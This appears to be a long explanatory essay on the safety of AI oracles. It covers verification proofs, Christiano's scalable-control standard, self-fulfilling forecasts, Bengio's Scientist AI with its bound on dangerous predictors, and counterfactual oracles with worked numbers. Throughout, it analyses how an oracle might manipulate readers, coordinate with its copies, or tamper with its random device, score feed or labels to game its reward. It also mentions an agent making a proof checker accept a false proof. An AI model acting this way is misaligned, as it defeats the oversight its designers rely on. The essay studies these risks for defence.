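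Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged formal verification, which uses proofs to check that software meets a specification, but said it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They thought a superintelligence could not be restricted this way and still help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, and that its designers could build it not to run them. But CSER does not claim that such a system would be easy to predict in practice.

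*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why testing cannot replace a proof. In the title, $\Pi_1$ marks a statement about every case, and $\Sigma_1$ a statement that some case exists. One successful attack proves that a program is unsafe, but no finite number of failed attacks proves that it is safe unless they cover every possibility. A better attacker finds a successful attack sooner, but its failures prove nothing about the attacks it has not tried.

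A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out the harm. Suppose a small filter program stands between an oracle and its reader and holds a list of 32 approved answers. The invariant is that the filter's output slot is either empty or holds an approved answer. The slot starts empty, each step either leaves it alone or copies an approved answer into it, and the filter sends only what is in the slot. The filter therefore never sends an unapproved answer, no matter how long it runs or how intelligent the oracle is.

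According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof guarantees safety only under four conditions. The software that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs, the underlying mathematics must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must express what people mean by it, and the program in the proof must match the machine in use. The first condition has already failed in practice. An OpenAI agent found two ways to make the proof checker Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers have since fixed the flaw. Unlimited capability most threatens the last condition, because the oracle can look for any difference between the proof and the machine, such as a cable that bypasses the filter.

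Designers can also make a system easier to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from components with proven properties and ensuring that the whole system always stops. If every run stops and the inputs have a fixed length, a checker can in principle try them all. That may be far too slow, because a question of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible forms (more than 10²⁴⁰). In their earlier preprint, Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default. The main difficulty is then writing a program that can recognise an unacceptable output.

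Fox has a different objection, which concerns Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem. By that theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Fox thinks that containment also depends on how a machine computes. A machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Another machine could give the same answer without writing the secret down. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that distinguishes the two machines, so Fox considers the question open. The HaltHarm proof doesn't need Rice's theorem, but it assumes that running *T* is harmless in itself, which is false if *T* can leak a secret as it runs.

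Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that programs as troublesome as HaltHarm are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Among 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6% of those whose behaviour he could establish were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught them all. But for any checker that used less than the full time limit, he could write a program that fooled it. Anyone who assumes unlimited capability has to expect such programs whenever the AI writes the code that the checker examines.

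A checker can still reject every unsafe program by accepting only simple, recognisable kinds of program, but it will also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with small models of programs. The simplest rule rejected any model that contained the forbidden action, even if the model would never perform it. This rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

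### Whether a useful design remains

Critics of the unlimited-capability assumption suspect that it rules out every useful design. Alfonseca and colleagues note that completely isolating a superintelligence could mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. Fox calls a completely contained machine pointless in practice, because without any information about the real world it could not help with any real problem.

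*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a formal version of this objection. It models self-rewriting as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether rewriting will change its safety. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

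The theorem again concerns every program at once, so it does not rule out a proof about one system that accepts only changes proven to be safe. An oracle's designers could also prevent it from changing at all. The oracle would then be narrow by Gumbau Mezquita's definition, even if it could answer questions on any subject, so his conclusion depends on an unusual meaning of "general". His claim that checking even a fixed, finite system may be impractical is more convincing. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, but too many for anyone to check.

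One form of the critics' objection is correct. Suppose the system may have any capability and any goal, and an engineer asks it whether a bridge will carry a certain load. If the bridge is too weak, a hostile system can still answer yes, and the bridge can collapse with people on it. Limiting the system to a yes or no doesn't prevent this, and no narrower channel could answer the question. If a wrong answer can seriously harm people who rely on it, no design that gives them the answer is safe for every goal the system might have. Questions whose answers people can check before acting, such as a request for a mathematical proof, are an exception.

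Defenders of the assumption respond by limiting the system's goals while leaving its capabilities unlimited. Armstrong and O'Rourke set the oracle's goal through its reward, and argue that their two designs can then answer many questions safely and usefully. Yudkowsky's Omni Test does not require a system to be useful at unlimited power. A system that suddenly gained such power could pass by noticing that something strange had happened and shutting itself down. It could do useful work the rest of the time.

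If the bridge oracle's only goal is to give the most accurate answer it can from the data it has, unlimited capability makes it more useful to the engineer and no more dangerous. But she depends on the oracle having that goal, and assuming unlimited capability gives her no reason to believe it does.

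## Assuming a scaled-up version of today's machine learning

If the engineer has any reason to believe that the bridge oracle's only goal is accuracy, that reason must come from how the developers built it. Under the learned-model assumption, the oracle is a scaled-up product of current training methods, so a safety argument can appeal to the training as well as to the channels.

Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control*, on Arbital, proposes a standard for safety techniques that fits this assumption. He calls a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. AI does not advance along a single scale, so he lists the kinds of progress he means, such as faster computers, better optimisation strategies, and richer classes of model that are easier to optimise over. He would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy,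 but not with one that depends on insights nobody has had yet.

A technique can fail this standard by becoming unsafe or by falling behind. If a user trains an AI to plan parties by rewarding it, her rewards are reliable only while she can tell a good plan from a bad one. Once the AI plans better than she does, her rewards favour plans that look good to her over plans that are good. A car that learns to drive by copying people falls behind instead. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, and a better learning algorithm only copies that delay more faithfully. An oracle that learns from ratings may become more convincing than accurate, and one that imitates experts may never be much better than they are.

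To find such failures early, Christiano considers the limit of this progress, a system that chooses whichever output maximises its reward signal. He credits this approach to the research institute MIRI, which uses a slightly different version. The set of capability profiles *C* then ranges from today's systems to that limit, and a technique has to work for every profile in the set. This requires more than a proof about a perfect maximiser, because *C* also includes the weaker oracle that overestimates the reward for naming a poisonous compound.

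Christiano did not mean this limiting case as a forecast. It assumes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, will remain the dominant method, which he thought plausible but unlikely. It also assumes that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He guessed that actual AI progress would need no special safety work, because people would learn to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do anything. But an engineer who is sure that a finished car will have all reasonable precautions would still work on its safety features. Imagining worse outcomes helps her find problems while there is time to solve them.

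### From incentives to selection

The limiting case defines the system's goal, but a trained model may not have the goal of maximising its reward. For this reason, Christiano objected in a 2019 discussion of a contest for oracle designs to arguments of the form "manipulation earns no reward, so the oracle won't manipulate". Such an argument describes what a reward-seeking model would do, but does not show that training produces one. He wanted arguments about selection instead, which would show that some model in the available class has the desired property and that training will find such a model.

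A proposal from the same discussion shows how far apart the two kinds of argument can be. The worry was that copies of an oracle, each answering a different question, might cooperate to make all the questions easier. One participant suggested subtracting from each copy's error the average error of the others. If *dᵢ* is the error on question *i*, and there are *n* questions, the new loss is

*Lᵢ* = *dᵢ* − (sum of the other errors) / (*n* − 1).

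For three questions with errors of 3, 6 and 9, the losses are −4.5, 0 and 4.5. They add up to zero, and still would if the copies cooperated to reduce every error to zero. Copies that care about their total loss therefore gain nothing by cooperating, which would count as an improvement if judged by incentives.

But the participant who made the proposal pointed out that the change has no effect on training. Gradient descent adjusts the model according to how the loss on question *i* varies with the answer to that question. The other errors do not depend on that answer, so subtracting them leaves every adjustment the same. The developers end up with the same model they would have had anyway, including any tendency to cooperate.

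An argument about selection has to specify a model class, a training method and a data set. When another participant asked Christiano which ones he would assume, he said the model class probably would not matter much. For the method, he suggested the usual practice of choosing the model that best predicts the data so far. Developers usually add a penalty for complexity, but he did not think this made an important difference.

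In this method, the data are already fixed when the developers compare models. Take the company whose shares trade near 100 but would fall to zero if a trusted oracle forecast zero. Last week the program in use published a forecast of 98, and the shares closed at 96. The developers now compare two new versions on this record. Version A would have forecast 97, an error of 1. Version B has a bug that makes it forecast zero, an error of 96, so the developers reject it.

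Now suppose the developers test each version by publishing its forecasts for a week and keep whichever has the smaller error. Version A forecasts 97 and misses by about 3. Version B forecasts zero, which makes the company fail, so its error is zero and the developers keep it. Neither version can plan or has gained any abilities, but the new selection method favours forecasts that make themselves come true.

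Training on a fixed record still does not rule out a planner, because a planner would also forecast honestly on that record. It is disputed whether such training would produce one. One argument that it would is that any general predictor constantly makes small decisions, such as which inputs to examine and when to stop computing, and training has shaped these decisions to improve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack its computer for more processing power, it would be natural for it to use that ability to improve accuracy too.

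The opposing argument is that training would have to produce clumsy planners before competent ones. A clumsy planner would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and distort its answer to influence the world. This would increase its error, so gradient descent would weaken the planning. The reply is that a model may behave perfectly while it is too weak to see any opportunity for influence, and then become able to recognise training before it makes such a mistake.

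Equal scores in training are not enough reason to expect a planner. A model that answers accurately in training and shows a picture of a paperclip everywhere else would also get a perfect score, but hardly anyone expects training to produce that. Expecting a planner requires a reason why training would favour planning in particular. The best candidate is that planning, unlike the paperclip picture, helps with hard predictions. This is plausible for questions that take many steps of reasoning to answer, but much less so for predicting tomorrow's river level from recent levels.

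### What historical data leave open

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, lists policies that would do equally well on historical data, where no outcome depended on the oracle's predictions, but could differ once people read the answers:

| What the oracle has learned to do | What it may do when its answers affect the world |
|---|---|
| Report its estimated probabilities | Give a self-fulfilling prediction, but without preferring one to another |
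| Maximise the expected score of its current answer | Choose the self-fulfilling prediction with the best expected score |
| Maximise the score of its answer once the outcome is known | Also try to make an earlier prediction come true |
| Maximise its total accuracy over all questions | Steer people towards asking many easy questions |
| Minimise its total error over all questions | Steer people towards asking fewer questions |

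Rubi and Johannes illustrate the difference between the first two policies with a question that has two possible outcomes, A and B. Whether the oracle gives A a probability of 80% or 30%, people react in a way that makes that probability correct. A common scoring rule gives the oracle the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, so its expected score is about −0.50 if it answers 80% and −0.61 if it answers 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score therefore answers 80%, while the policy of simply reporting estimates doesn't favour either answer.

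Rubi and Johannes suggest that training may favour simple reporting. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate what to report. On historical data this extra calculation never improves the score, so a training method that prefers simpler models should leave it out. This is the kind of argument about selection that Christiano asked for, but it is quite limited, because the simple reporter may still give a self-fulfilling prediction, and nobody knows which one it would choose.

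A consequence-blind oracle avoids the problem, because only one answer is correct if the rest of the world is held fixed. Developers might get such an oracle by keeping it from learning that it exists. They could try to find and delete that knowledge, or remove every hint of it from the training data. Rubi and Johannes think this would be hard to do reliably and might make the oracle less accurate. A capable oracle might infer its own existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. Better learning makes this inference more likely, so the approach is a poor fit for Christiano's standard.

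The alternative is an oracle that knows about its influence but does not use that knowledge when choosing an answer. Rubi and Johannes think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia, where the oracle cares only about its current answer. Ordinary training could plausibly produce myopia, although current methods cannot confirm that an oracle has it. Myopia would remove the last two policies in the table but not the second. It also might not stop copies from cooperating, if each copy reasons that the others will decide as it does.

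### Scientist AI

Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to produce a disinterested predictor through the choice of training method and data. Bengio proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is developing it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third, so its safety argument puts no upper bound on the system's intelligence.

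Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, contrast this with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. Their Predictor receives a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). Its target is

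*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*),

where *P*₀ is a broad set of initial probabilities and *Dₙ* is a fixed data set of *n* records. In other words, the right answer is whatever probability follows from updating those initial probabilities on the data.

The data need special preparation, because most text records what people chose to say. A model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore attribute each claim to its source. The false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, for example, would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about the people making the claims without having to treat the claims as true. The truth of each claim becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor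 uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this preparation must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it.

The training rule is called consequence-invariance. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the effects of publishing an answer, but they may not reward or select a Predictor because of those effects. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions by their errors after publication, which is how version B was chosen in the share-price example. Developers may add outcomes observed later to a larger data set for a new training run. But abandoning a line of Predictors because their published forecasts turned out badly would also be selection by consequences.

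Self-fulfilling predictions need a further step. Bengio and colleagues would ask the Predictor separately what would happen if it published each possible answer. In the share-price case, it would predict that a forecast of 98 would be roughly right and a forecast of zero would be exactly right, because publishing zero would ruin the company. Ordinary code outside the Predictor then chooses between the answers by a rule people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another rule, choosing the answer that commits the least about the future. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these "what if" questions is still an open problem.

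This moves the choice out of the model, where nobody can see it, and into a program that people can check. But someone still has to decide which outcome is better. Rubi and Johannes warn that asking an oracle to choose the best prediction for humanity brings back the alignment problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. The program needs a usable description of harm, though not a full account of human values.

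Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, and use an example to show what it can prevent. A marker moves left or right along a number line. The Predictor publishes the probability that the next move will be to the right, and within limits, whatever it publishes becomes the true probability. Left and right are otherwise mirror images. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them symmetrically, so if it favours moving right at −3, it must favour moving left by the same amount at 3, and it can favour neither at 0. It therefore cannot steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, since that would require favouring the right at both 0 and 3. However, it could steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition prevents steering only where the situation has a suitable symmetry.

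### A bound on dangerous predictors

The definition describes the training, but a careful training process could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind a safety filter would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen threshold. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, so that each band contains Predictors that match the target about equally well. The theorem says that at any stage of training,

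probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the model's parameters are random. Training can multiply the fraction in any band by at most *C*_bad, so during training the fraction in every band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it cannot be higher either. If *R*_shell were one in a billion and *C*_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C*_bad were 100 million, the bound would be one in ten.

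The argument therefore depends on the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Causing that harm might require the Predictor to approve 100 harmful replies for each user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

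They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This qualification matters because one fault could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, a Predictor might underestimate the danger of any reply written in a soothing tone. If one Predictor in a million had that fault, the fraction would be one in a million, no matter how many users the chatbot had. A planner's coordinated errors would also have a single cause, its goal.

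Another difficulty with *R*_shell is that the theorem needs dangerous Predictors to be rare even among accurate ones. This is a stronger claim than that networks with random parameters almost never have a coherent plan, because such networks almost never predict the world accurately. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and support the stronger claim with a structural argument, but nobody has yet established that argument formally for a specific harm.

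The case for a small *C*_bad is that training does not reward harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The earlier dispute about planners applies here. If planning makes a model more accurate on hard questions, training would tend to favour planners for their accuracy, regardless of the consequences of publishing their answers. Consequence-invariance would not prevent this. The theorem shows how much depends on this dispute but does not settle it.

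Bengio and colleagues say that neither *R*_shell nor *C*_bad can be computed directly in practice, but they propose tests. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of training loss, and finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small. They could also check whether features of the training process, such as the size of the gradients, identify the members of a stand-in group of dangerous Predictors. If they do, *C*_bad may be large. Failing to find such Predictors or features would not prove that either number is small.

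### What the argument assumes about capability

Most inability arguments weaken as a system improves, but Bengio claims that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. He argues that the training objective has a single best solution, the honest probabilities, and that more computing power brings the Predictor closer to it. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this claim for the limit of unlimited computation, and the proof doesn't need *C*_bad. The theorem about bands is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that real training produces.

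The argument does require the Predictor to have some minimum capability, because the Predictor also serves as its own safety filter. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the program withholds the answer. A Predictor that was good at predicting chemistry but poor at predicting people might have underestimated the risk of harm, leading the program to release the answer.

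A filter that judges each answer correctly can still let the total risk grow too high. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If it blocked any answer that would raise the log-odds by 0.1 or more, it would still release 100 answers that each raised them by 0.09. If the risk started at 1% and these effects added up, it would rise to about 99%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the filter would keep the total risk low if it used the ideal probabilities *Pₙ*. That assumption needs checking for each harm and each way of using the system.

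The bound also leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. If the Predictor has poor data on the steel in the engineer's bridge and wrongly predicts that the bridge will hold, that one error may be enough to kill people. The bound also excludes misuse by people, deliberately corrupted data, and interactions between several Predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system, which would also need independent verification and operational controls.

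### Objections to Scientist AI

One objection in the online discussion of the 2025 proposal is that a predictor is too easily turned into an agent to provide much safety. For example, a program that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move. Bengio now makes use of the same fact. In his interview with Wiblin, he explains that an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and that choosing actions by those estimates produces an agent. The 2026 theorem does not provide the guarantees he expects for such an agent, because it concerns goals that arise within the Predictor. The safety of agents built around the Predictor is left for later work.

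The same critic doubted that a single best solution removes the system's freedom to choose. Several theories might fit the data but give different answers about everything else, and a superintelligent system could pick any of them without anyone noticing. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system would average over such theories. If two equally likely theories put the chance of a flood at 90% and 10%, the correct output is 50%, and a Predictor that reported 90% would be making an error. This is a good answer for the ideal Predictor, but a real one only approximates the average. On questions where nobody can calculate the right answer, its developers may not be able to tell whether the approximation is biased.

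A related worry is that the Predictor might have knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by having it reason through explicit statements, each with its own probability, so that a conclusion has to agree with the steps behind it. They accept that knowledge it cannot put into words could remain hidden. In that case, they again claim that using such knowledge to cause harm would require a rare pattern of coordinated errors.

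Another participant in the 2025 discussion offered a more modest defence that doesn't need a sharp line between predictors and agents. On this view, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if those outcomes are far in the future, and if the model's outputs have to act through much of the world to bring them about. Training a system to raise a company's share price over several years would be near the dangerous end, scoring a predictor directly on its outputs is near the safe end, and reinforcement learning for current language models falls in between. This supports Scientist AI as safer than most current methods, but it doesn't provide a number like the one in the theorem.

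Christiano's standard is whether the design would survive further progress. Faster computers should help, if the argument about the single best solution is right. But *C*_bad depends on the training process and *R*_shell on the distribution of models before training, so evidence about either may not carry over to a better optimiser or a richer model class. The developers would have to make the case again, and it is unclear whether this would be routine or would need new ideas each time.

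The design could also fail by falling behind competing systems. Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI could reuse most current techniques and data, and might even be more capable than present systems. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to existing methods. At the time of the interview in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version would cost billions.

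## A worked case: the oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Scientist AI relies on careful training to produce a predictor that ignores the effects of its published answers. The counterfactual oracle is meant to achieve the same result more simply, by rewarding the predictor only when nobody reads its answer. The argument for its safety is short enough to give in full. Most objections assume a more capable system, so the oracle is a good case for seeing how each added capability weakens the argument.

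Armstrong and O'Rourke begin with a design that is safe but useless. If operators always switched an oracle off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating them, but it would also gain nothing by being accurate. Their solution is to randomly select a small share of answers that people never see. In these cases, which they call erasures, an automatic program records the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. In every other episode, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer.

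### Deriving the best answer

Let *F* be the quantity in question, such as Friday's closing price, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. Let *E* be the event of erasure, and let *I*_E equal 1 if *E* happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule. This means that the expected score is highest when *o* equals 𝔼(*F*), the expected value of *F*. A common example is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. If *F* has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the expected score is −*σ*² − (*μ* − *o*)². The oracle cannot change the first term unless its answer influences *F*, and the second term is at its best, zero, when *o* = *μ*.

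Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* also gives a proper scoring rule:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) *g*′(*o*).

Its expected value is *g*(*o*) + (*μ* − *o*) *g*′(*o*), which is the height at *μ* of the tangent to *g* at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when *o* = *μ*.

The oracle's best answer then follows in four steps:

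1. The reward is zero without erasure, so the expected reward is P(*E*) × 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*).
2. A random device decides whether *E* happens, so P(*E*) does not depend on *o*. The oracle therefore does best by maximising 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*).
3. When *E* happens nobody reads *o*, so *o* cannot influence *F*, and 𝔼(*F* | *E*, *o*) = 𝔼(*F* | *E*).
4. *S* is a proper scoring rule, so the best answer is *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*).

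In the share-price example, a forecast of zero can't frighten investors if nobody reads it. The shares close near 98 and the forecast is off by about 98, so the planner that ruined the company under ordinary scoring now forecasts 98. It also gains nothing from an answer that would persuade a reader to release the oracle, because people read its answers only in episodes that earn no reward.

The same reward can cover several questions if their scores are added together. It can also elicit the most likely outcome. Suppose the oracle names one outcome and gives its probability *o*, and the program scores *o* against 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An honest probability *p* earns an expected score of *g*(*p*). If *g*(*p*) = *p*², outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would earn expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the most likely one.

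The program must score every answer without human help, which limits the questions operators can ask. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces useful answers only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The operators must also avoid putting the question to another oracle after an erasure, even though they still want the answer. If the first oracle expects them to ask another, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

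### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, the profit is 0.7 times that amount plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company as input and learned only from episodes in which its forecast was erased before anyone read it.

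Its error on hidden forecasts went to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Take the company that would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. The oracle learns to forecast 6, and when people read this the profit becomes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The actual profit is 1.3 times the published forecast, so every published forecast is too low. Under the experiment's rules, the mean squared error on published forecasts should level off at about 19. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, which may be all an investor needs.

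A predictor trained on published forecasts would behave differently. After seeing 7.8 it would raise its forecast to 7.8, and the profit would rise to 8.88. The next forecasts would lead to profits of about 9.53 and 9.92, and the process would settle where the forecast equals the outcome:

*o* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*, so *o* = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5.

This predictor ends up making no errors, but its forecast has raised the company's profit by three quarters. Only one forecast is self-fulfilling in this case, so the predictor has no choice to make.

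The same numbers show the harm in asking again after an erasure. If the operators always ask a second counterfactual oracle, it forecasts 6. People usually read this forecast, and when they do, the profit is 7.8. The first oracle learns from these cases, so it forecasts almost 7.8 instead of 6. Each further oracle in the sequence moves the first one's forecast closer to 10.5. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question, because they will want all their questions answered.

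A counterfactual answer can be useful even if it is badly wrong as a forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care reduces that chance from 90% to 20%. A predictor that maximises its accuracy answers exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% die, so the answer is wrong by 20 points, while any higher answer would bring extra care and be wrong by at least 50. If patients without a prediction get no extra care, a counterfactual oracle would answer 90%. The patients would then get extra care, and only 20% would die.

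Hiding answers would harm some patients. If the hospital hid 1% of the answers, about 100 out of every 10,000 such patients would go without extra care, and about 90 of those 100 would die instead of 20. This harm would not arise in forecasting company profits, but it could rule out the design for some of the questions that matter most.

The experiment confirms that an ordinary network gets the right target when it learns only from hidden forecasts. It provides no evidence about manipulation, because a network whose only input is a company's name cannot represent the people who read its forecasts.

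### An ordinary learner

Dai's version of the design uses supervised learning and has three features besides its simple scoring program. The correct answer, or label, comes from a process that the oracle's output cannot influence. The oracle keeps learning while in use, so it can adjust as the world changes. Training episodes are chosen at random, so an erasure means that an episode has been chosen for training.

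Dai took the last feature from Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect labelled data, train a system and then deploy it. The data gradually go out of date and may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. Christiano proposes waiting until the system has answered before deciding whether the episode will be used for training. If the system cannot predict that decision, it cannot tell training episodes from the rest, so a system that behaves well in the training episodes must also behave well in the others.

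This argument is about what training selects as well as about incentives, and it is a good one for an ordinary learner. The main drawback is the amount of data needed. If the operators hide 1% of the answers, 1,000 training episodes take about 100,000 questions. At one question a week, as in the share-price example, this would take more than 1,900 years. Hiding half the answers would reduce the total to 2,000 questions, but then nobody could use half the answers. One participant in the online discussion suggested training the oracle on historical data first and using erasure only to keep it up to date. This is a sensible compromise, although the oracle may perform very badly while it adjusts to a change.

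The zero reward can also cause problems for an ordinary learner, because zero is a perfect score under the squared-error rule. A program that learned from every episode could be trained as if 99% of its answers were perfect. The simplest solution is to skip learning in episodes where someone reads the answer, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment.

Another critic worried that an oracle learning this slowly would spend a long time trying random answers, and might happen to produce a message that persuades people to release it. The reply was that the chance is infinitesimal unless something pushes the oracle towards such messages, and nothing in this training does. That seems right for a learner that prints numbers.

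Other oracles are a more serious problem, even if none of them can plan. A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that several groups might each run a counterfactual oracle for the same market. When one group hides its answer, people still read the other groups' answers. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind both forecasting semiconductor prices.

Suppose two firms forecast the profit of the company worth 6 in the experiment. Each hides 1% of its answers independently, and investors react to the other firm's forecast, or to the average if they can read both. Whenever the first firm hides its forecast, investors can almost always read the second firm's forecast, *b*, so the first oracle learns to predict

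*a* = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*b*) + 0.01 × 6.

The second oracle learns the same rule with *a* and *b* swapped, and both settle at about 10.4, almost the self-fulfilling value that erasure was supposed to avoid. If the firms used the same random numbers and hid their forecasts together, both oracles would forecast 6. The design therefore needs competitors to cooperate, at least if their forecasts influence the same outcome.

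Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this completely would require a different counterfactual, a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no real episode takes place in such a world. Forecasts about that world might also be of little use for questions about AI policy. As a compromise, they suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if people instead read a fixed answer from a much simpler oracle. If the simple oracle always printed 5, for example, the forecast for the company worth 6 would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2, and it would not be self-fulfilling.

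### A planner that understands its scoring

Now suppose the oracle can plan and understands how it earns its reward. The derivation still holds if the oracle can influence the outcome only through its answer and the scoring program works as intended. But steps 2 and 3 describe machinery that a capable planner might be able to interfere with.

Step 2 assumes that the oracle cannot influence the random device. If it could control the device, it would prevent erasure under the squared-error rule, because the score is never positive and preventing erasure guarantees a zero. Under a rule that gave positive scores, it would cause erasure every time, and nobody would get any answers. Step 3 assumes that a hidden answer stays hidden. The program also takes the value of *F* from a source chosen in advance, such as an exchange's price feed, and corrupting the feed may be easier for the planner than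 predicting the price.

Turner had objected that making the scoring program hard to hack brings back the problems of boxing. Dai asked whether the risk wasn't at least much smaller when the program only compares a stored output with an independent label. He then noticed that even a model optimised to minimise the true distance between its output and the label, rather than to falsify the score, could reduce that distance by changing the label. The developers would need a model that minimises the distance while ignoring its own influence on the label. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and thought it made inner alignment harder than he had supposed.

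Dai's question still has some force. A program that subtracts one stored number from another gives the oracle far fewer opportunities for manipulation than a person who reads the answer and decides its reward. That could be enough to prevent manipulation by a planner of limited skill. For a planner with unlimited capability, the hardest case Armstrong and O'Rourke try to cover, it is enough only if no channel leads from the oracle to the program, the feed or the random device. They acknowledge this condition when they say that their argument applies only if the validation system is not vulnerable to manipulation.

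One critic was only partly right to add that nobody could detect such tampering, because the design forbids people to look at hidden answers. Operators could inspect the answer after the program has scored it and the episode has ended, when it can no longer affect *F*. But a sufficiently skilled planner might leave no sign of tampering in the answer.

Dai also listed a problem that does not depend on manipulation. An oracle that can't predict something exactly has to approximate it, and the approximation might be unsafe. For example, an oracle asked what a human adviser would recommend might give the recommendation of something like a person but with different values.

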